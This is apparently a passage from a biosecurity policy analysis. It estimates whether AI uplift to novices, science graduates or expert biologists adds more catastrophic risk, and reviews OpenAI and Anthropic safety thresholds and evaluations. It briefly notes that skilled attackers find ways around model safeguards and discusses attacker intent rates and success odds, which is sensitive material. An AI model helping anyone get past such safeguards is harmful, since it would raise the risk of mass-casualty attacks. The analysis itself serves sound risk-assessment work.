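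Defenders' responses could change all the results. Murray and colleagues leave them out because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Halstead and Righetti surveyed people about two policies, keeping AI models behind safeguards and giving defenders four months of access before a public release. The median respondent thought each policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about how much. Some expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, while more sophisticated ones found ways around them. If so, experts would account for a larger share of the remaining risk, and a risk model that left out safeguards would overstate the novices' share.

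Breaking the calculation into parts makes such disagreements easier to locate. Two people who agree on the total may disagree about both intent and skill, and would then respond very differently to a new trial. But experts can agree on every part and still all be wrong about something the model omits, such as a wave of new attackers after one attack proves profitable. Righetti, and later Halstead and Righetti, therefore also asked people to estimate the total risk directly. Some of Righetti's reviewers gave direct estimates that differed from what their inputs implied, but overall the model came close to the direct estimates. In the worm survey, direct estimates of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The worm model's increase of $1 billion to $10 billion isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the first major worm. Both groups had read drafts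 of the reports before giving their estimates.

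## Whether novices or experts matter more

Analysts who worry mainly about novices and those who worry mainly about experts agree on most of the facts but disagree about which danger is larger. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns both about people with minimal expertise recreating biological threats and about highly skilled people getting help with weapons. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls these dangers "Novice Uplift" and "Expert Enhancement". Novices add more harm than experts if the product of four quantities is larger for them: the number of people, the share who intend harm, how much AI raises their chance of success, and the damage per success. Most of the arguments are about one or two of these quantities.

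### The argument from numbers

The usual argument that novices matter more starts with how many of them there are. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the means. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans. The US has perhaps 200,000 people with doctorates in biology, so at the same rate the expected number of willing experts is 0.2. With 1,500 willing novices for every willing expert, experts matter more only if AI adds over 1,500 times as much expected harm to each expert's attempt as to each novice's.

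The argument assumes that biologists are no more willing to attack than anyone else and that AI helps untrained people about as much as it helps biologists. Righetti's figures contradict both assumptions. In his AI scenario, the chance of success in the laboratory rises by 0.9 percentage points for people without a relevant degree and by 20 points for laboratory biologists. About a third of the untrained people who succeed there would get past the practical obstacles, compared with about two-thirds of the biologists. AI therefore adds about 45 times as much to a biologist's chance of releasing a virus as to an untrained person's. Righetti also puts biologists' intent rate today at 30 times that of people without a degree. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 1,350, which nearly offsets the novices' greater numbers. If intent stayed the same, AI would add about as much risk through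 biologists as through the untrained majority.

Even at today's intent rate, graduates in science and engineering would add more than three times as much risk as either of the other groups. AI raises their laboratory success by 10 points, and 20 million of them have enough money to try. Because there are more of them, people without doctorates do add more risk in total than people with doctorates, but mainly through those with some technical training.

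Another argument that novices matter more is that experts can already do most of what AI could teach them. This is truer of routine hacking than of biology, where Righetti gives even a laboratory biologist only a 20% chance of making a virus. AI could help such biologists a lot, but few of them would try. If AI raised their laboratory success rate to 100%, they would add about 24 releases per 1,000 years. Graduates would add as many if their success rate rose by only 12 percentage points.

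A large enough group will include some attackers even if only a tiny share of its members intend to attack. Righetti's current rates imply about two attempts a year by people without a relevant degree, 0.6 by graduates, and 0.045 by biologists, or one every 22 years. Biologists make fewer than 2% of the attempts but account for about 70% of the expected releases, because their attempts succeed much more often. Who the typical attacker is therefore depends on whether an analyst counts attempts or successes.

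### What past attackers show

The best-known biological attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its weapons, and Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, was a senior researcher in American biodefence. These cases are some evidence that biologists are more willing to attack than assumed in the head count. If one biologist in a million were willing, the chance that a group of 200,000 included at least one would be only about 18%. But one suspect is too few to estimate a rate from, and whoever sent the letters may not have wanted to kill millions.

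The cases are weaker evidence about who would attack with AI's help. Before AI, an attacker usually needed training to get far enough to become well known, so both sides of the dispute would expect the famous cases to involve trained people. If AI removes that requirement, future attackers may have different backgrounds.

Trained attackers have also done less harm than one might expect from their resources. According to Righetti, Aum spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. South Africa spent an estimated $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq $80 million. Yet investigators know of no deaths from Aum's biological attacks, and its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway, used nerve gas. The anthrax letters killed five people. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which required no biology and cost al-Qaeda about $900,000, killed nearly 3,000.

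Trained attackers' failures are only partly reassuring, because AI might supply what some of them lacked. If Ivins did send the letters, a chatbot could have taught him little about anthrax because he already knew so much. But Aum's Seiichi Endo was a virologist working outside his field, on a bacterium and its toxin, and help with troubleshooting could have made a real difference to him. The Aum case therefore gives more reason to worry about scientists working outside their field than about experts working within it.

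### People in the middle

Scientists from neighbouring fields and competent programmers who have never worked in security fall between novices and experts. If AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor, this middle group may well gain the most percentage points, because they start with a better chance of success than novices and have more room to improve than experts.

Righetti's model can't measure how much this matters, because it doesn't treat scientists from neighbouring fields as a separate group. He leaves out about 7,900 of the doctorates that American universities award each year in biology and bioengineering. Applying his allowances for age, money and the rest of the world gives about 265,000 people. If AI raised their laboratory success by 20 percentage points, and they were as willing to attack as laboratory biologists and as good at getting past practical obstacles,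 they would add about 11 releases per 1,000 years, compared with 6 from laboratory biologists and 20 from graduates at today's intent rate. These assumptions are generous, since many of the 265,000 may never have worked with viruses, but a group that the model doesn't separate out could still add more risk than its experts.

Trials give the idea little support so far. Technical participants gained less than novices in RAND's hacking trial, though the difference may be due to chance. The Active Site trial admitted only beginners, so it could not compare them with experts. The clearest support is the case of the computing students in Changsha, who knew how to test the flaws that AI found. If AI can do the whole job alone, people like them lose their advantage over novices.

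Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a novice. An engineer who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice to a virologist, but has more technical training than most people. Two analysts with this same engineer in mind could disagree about whether AI mostly helps novices or people with intermediate skill.

### Who gains first

People who think experts matter more often argue that experts should get dangerous help from a new model before novices do, because an expert knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and can act on a right one. If so, a trial with novices gives a late warning, because experts may have had the capability for years by the time novices show a gain. The Active Site trial found that AI didn't help beginners finish more often, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much the same models could help an experienced researcher.

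The break-even condition supports part of this argument. As long as novices gain nothing from AI, experts add more harm if they gain anything at all. But novices may overtake experts before a trial can detect the novices' gain. With 1,000 novice attackers per expert and a hundredfold difference in damage, as in the invented example, novices add more harm once their gain exceeds a tenth of the experts' gain. If AI has given experts 15 percentage points, that threshold is 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 580 people in each group. Active Site had about 77, so a novice trial of its size would give a late warning even about novices.

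But experts don't always gain first. A professor would learn little from a model with the knowledge of a good student, while a beginner could learn a lot. The NCSC expected roughly this pattern for phishing. And if AI can do the whole job, as it did with RAND's hacking challenges, everyone with access gains the ability at the same time, so a trial with experts gives no earlier warning. The argument that experts gain first is more convincing for laboratory work, where the user still has to judge the AI's advice and carry it out.

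Experts are also harder to test than novices because they differ more from one another. One may be a researcher with three years' experience and another a professor with twenty. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. Researchers then compare each expert's two results, so differences in experience matter much less. But an expert who learns something from AI during the first task may use that knowledge in the second, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

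Such a trial should also measure speed, because cutting the time a task takes by 40% would allow up to 1.7 times as many attempts in a year. Faster work may add little to the harm done by a group that rarely attacks, but a lot to the harm done by a criminal gang or an intelligence service that attacks constantly.

### When damage depends on skill

Many people who worry about experts think the worst attacks require skill. Righetti instead assumes that an epidemic kills the same number of people whoever starts it. This is reasonable if everyone uses the same virus, because the attacker's skill no longer matters once the virus is spreading. The same goes for a computer worm. But a skilled attacker may choose or design a more dangerous virus. Skill matters even more in attacks that don't spread by themselves, such as espionage, where the attacker has to find valuable data and avoid detection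 for months.

The gap in damage wouldn't have to be very large for experts to matter more than novices. In Righetti's AI scenario, graduates add 42 releases per 1,000 years and biologists add 6, so the two groups would add equal harm if an epidemic started by a biologist killed about seven times as many people as one started by a graduate. His hundredfold range for deaths per epidemic makes a sevenfold difference possible, but there is no direct evidence for one.

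A new virus that only biologists could make would produce a difference of about that size. In Righetti's scenario with a new virus, each release causes six times as many expected deaths. The table compares each group's share of the expected deaths that AI adds, first with known viruses and then if only biologists could use the new one:

| | Everyone uses known viruses | Only biologists can use the new virus |
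|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 10% | 55% |
| Science and engineering bachelors | 69% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 21% | 10% |

The number of attackers and their chances of releasing a virus are the same in both columns. Only the harm per release by biologists has changed, and that is enough to reverse the ranking. Restricting who can use the discovery also makes experts matter more, even though it makes the world safer than if everyone could use it.

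Righetti says his estimates might be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk, because he models the spread of known skills more than any increase in what the most skilled attackers can do. His classification of attackers has five tiers, from non-expert individuals to world-class teams that may have state support and budgets of up to $10 billion, but his model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people. Adding larger organisations could only raise the total, and most of the increase would come from skilled people, so the model probably also understates experts' share.

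Righetti's figures are a lower bound only if his estimates for the attackers he includes are about right. Leaving out other attackers makes the total too low, but intent rates that are too high would make it too high, and his are very uncertain. The model also omits AI's help to defenders, such as faster vaccine development, so the figures don't measure AI's net effect on safety.

Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly equipped groups to gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level. But these groups can combine the help with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories, so even a modest improvement could add more harm in absolute terms. Insiders have a different advantage, because their permission to handle a dangerous organism lets them bypass checks that would stop an outsider. An AI model can't give a novice that access, and safeguards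 on the model do little to stop an insider who already has it.

### Skill levels in companies' safety policies

AI companies have to decide which kind of help should trigger stronger safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many traditional biosecurity frameworks assume that only a few well-resourced people and institutions have the most dangerous capabilities. The leading AI companies' policies instead start with a threshold for people who have some technical education, and add a separate threshold for new weapons.

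OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its two levels High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, names its thresholds after the weapons involved. For biology and chemistry, they describe users as follows:

| Threshold | Whom the AI helps | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
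| OpenAI: Critical | "An expert", or no one if the AI does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention |
| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | "A well-resourced team" that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Designing and using new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

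OpenAI's "novice" therefore has a relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of basic training is a science or engineering degree. These thresholds fit the graduates who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's model. They fit people with no technical training less well, though an AI model that could help such people obtain a weapon would presumably help graduates too.

The lower thresholds guard against treating a model as safe just because it only repeats what specialists already know. That knowledge could still be dangerous in the hands of many more people, and OpenAI lists the harm as more frequent attacks with known agents. The upper thresholds prevent the same mistake when beginners still fail with a model. OpenAI warns that a new threat of this kind could kill millions. It requires safeguards before releasing a model at High, and at Critical it requires a halt to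 further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold if it can replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The threshold partly addresses the danger from scientists who are capable but lack one kind of expertise. But a model that made those few hundred specialists much more productive, without being able to replace any of them, might not cross it. Anthropic (2026) records adding a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revising the one for novel weapons in May 2026.

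OpenAI defines neither of its two levels by help to experts with known threats. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has three tiers for these weapons. The lowest tier includes AI models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them. The next tier requires meaningful help for novices, and the top one requires a new threat or full automation. In Righetti's model, doubling laboratory success among biologists alone would raise today's yearly risk by about 70%. An AI model that did this without helping graduates could stay in the lowest tier.

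The wording also doesn't specify how many people must benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Applied to Righetti's 20 million graduates, 0.01% would be 2,000 more people able to make a virus in a laboratory, a 1% increase on the about 200,000 who already can. Enabling all the graduates would be an increase of almost a hundredfold. Without a specified number, two evaluators could disagree about whether the same trial result meant the model had reached High. OpenAI often avoids this problem by acting cautiously. For example, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

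For hacking, OpenAI defines its levels mainly by what the AI can do. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The middle tier of the Frontier Governance Framework refers to substantial help for "small organizations", which specifies their size but says nothing about their skill.

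This approach makes sense when AI can do most of an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI didn't have to know how skilled Astra's users would be to make either judgment. But the approach can miss help that depends on the user. As AI Lab Watch notes, AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

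Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would replace the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

The user's skill also affects which safeguards will work. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt protections that even a well-resourced team couldn't reliably defeat, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard by itself. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for known weapons to a wider range of uses.

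### What a test of one group misses

A company that tests only graduates could miss the source of more than half of the added deaths, even if its trial were perfect. If only biologists could use a new virus, they would account for 55% of the added deaths and graduates for 35%. Testing only biologists would leave a larger gap with known viruses, where graduates account for 69% of the added deaths and biologists for 10%.

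OpenAI has begun testing abilities that might matter more to experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI based it on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and originality. In a third, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

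These tests are relevant to OpenAI's Critical level because a model that can choose promising experiments or invent methods might help an expert develop something new. But they measure what the model can do by itself, and an expert might have chosen the same experiments without it.
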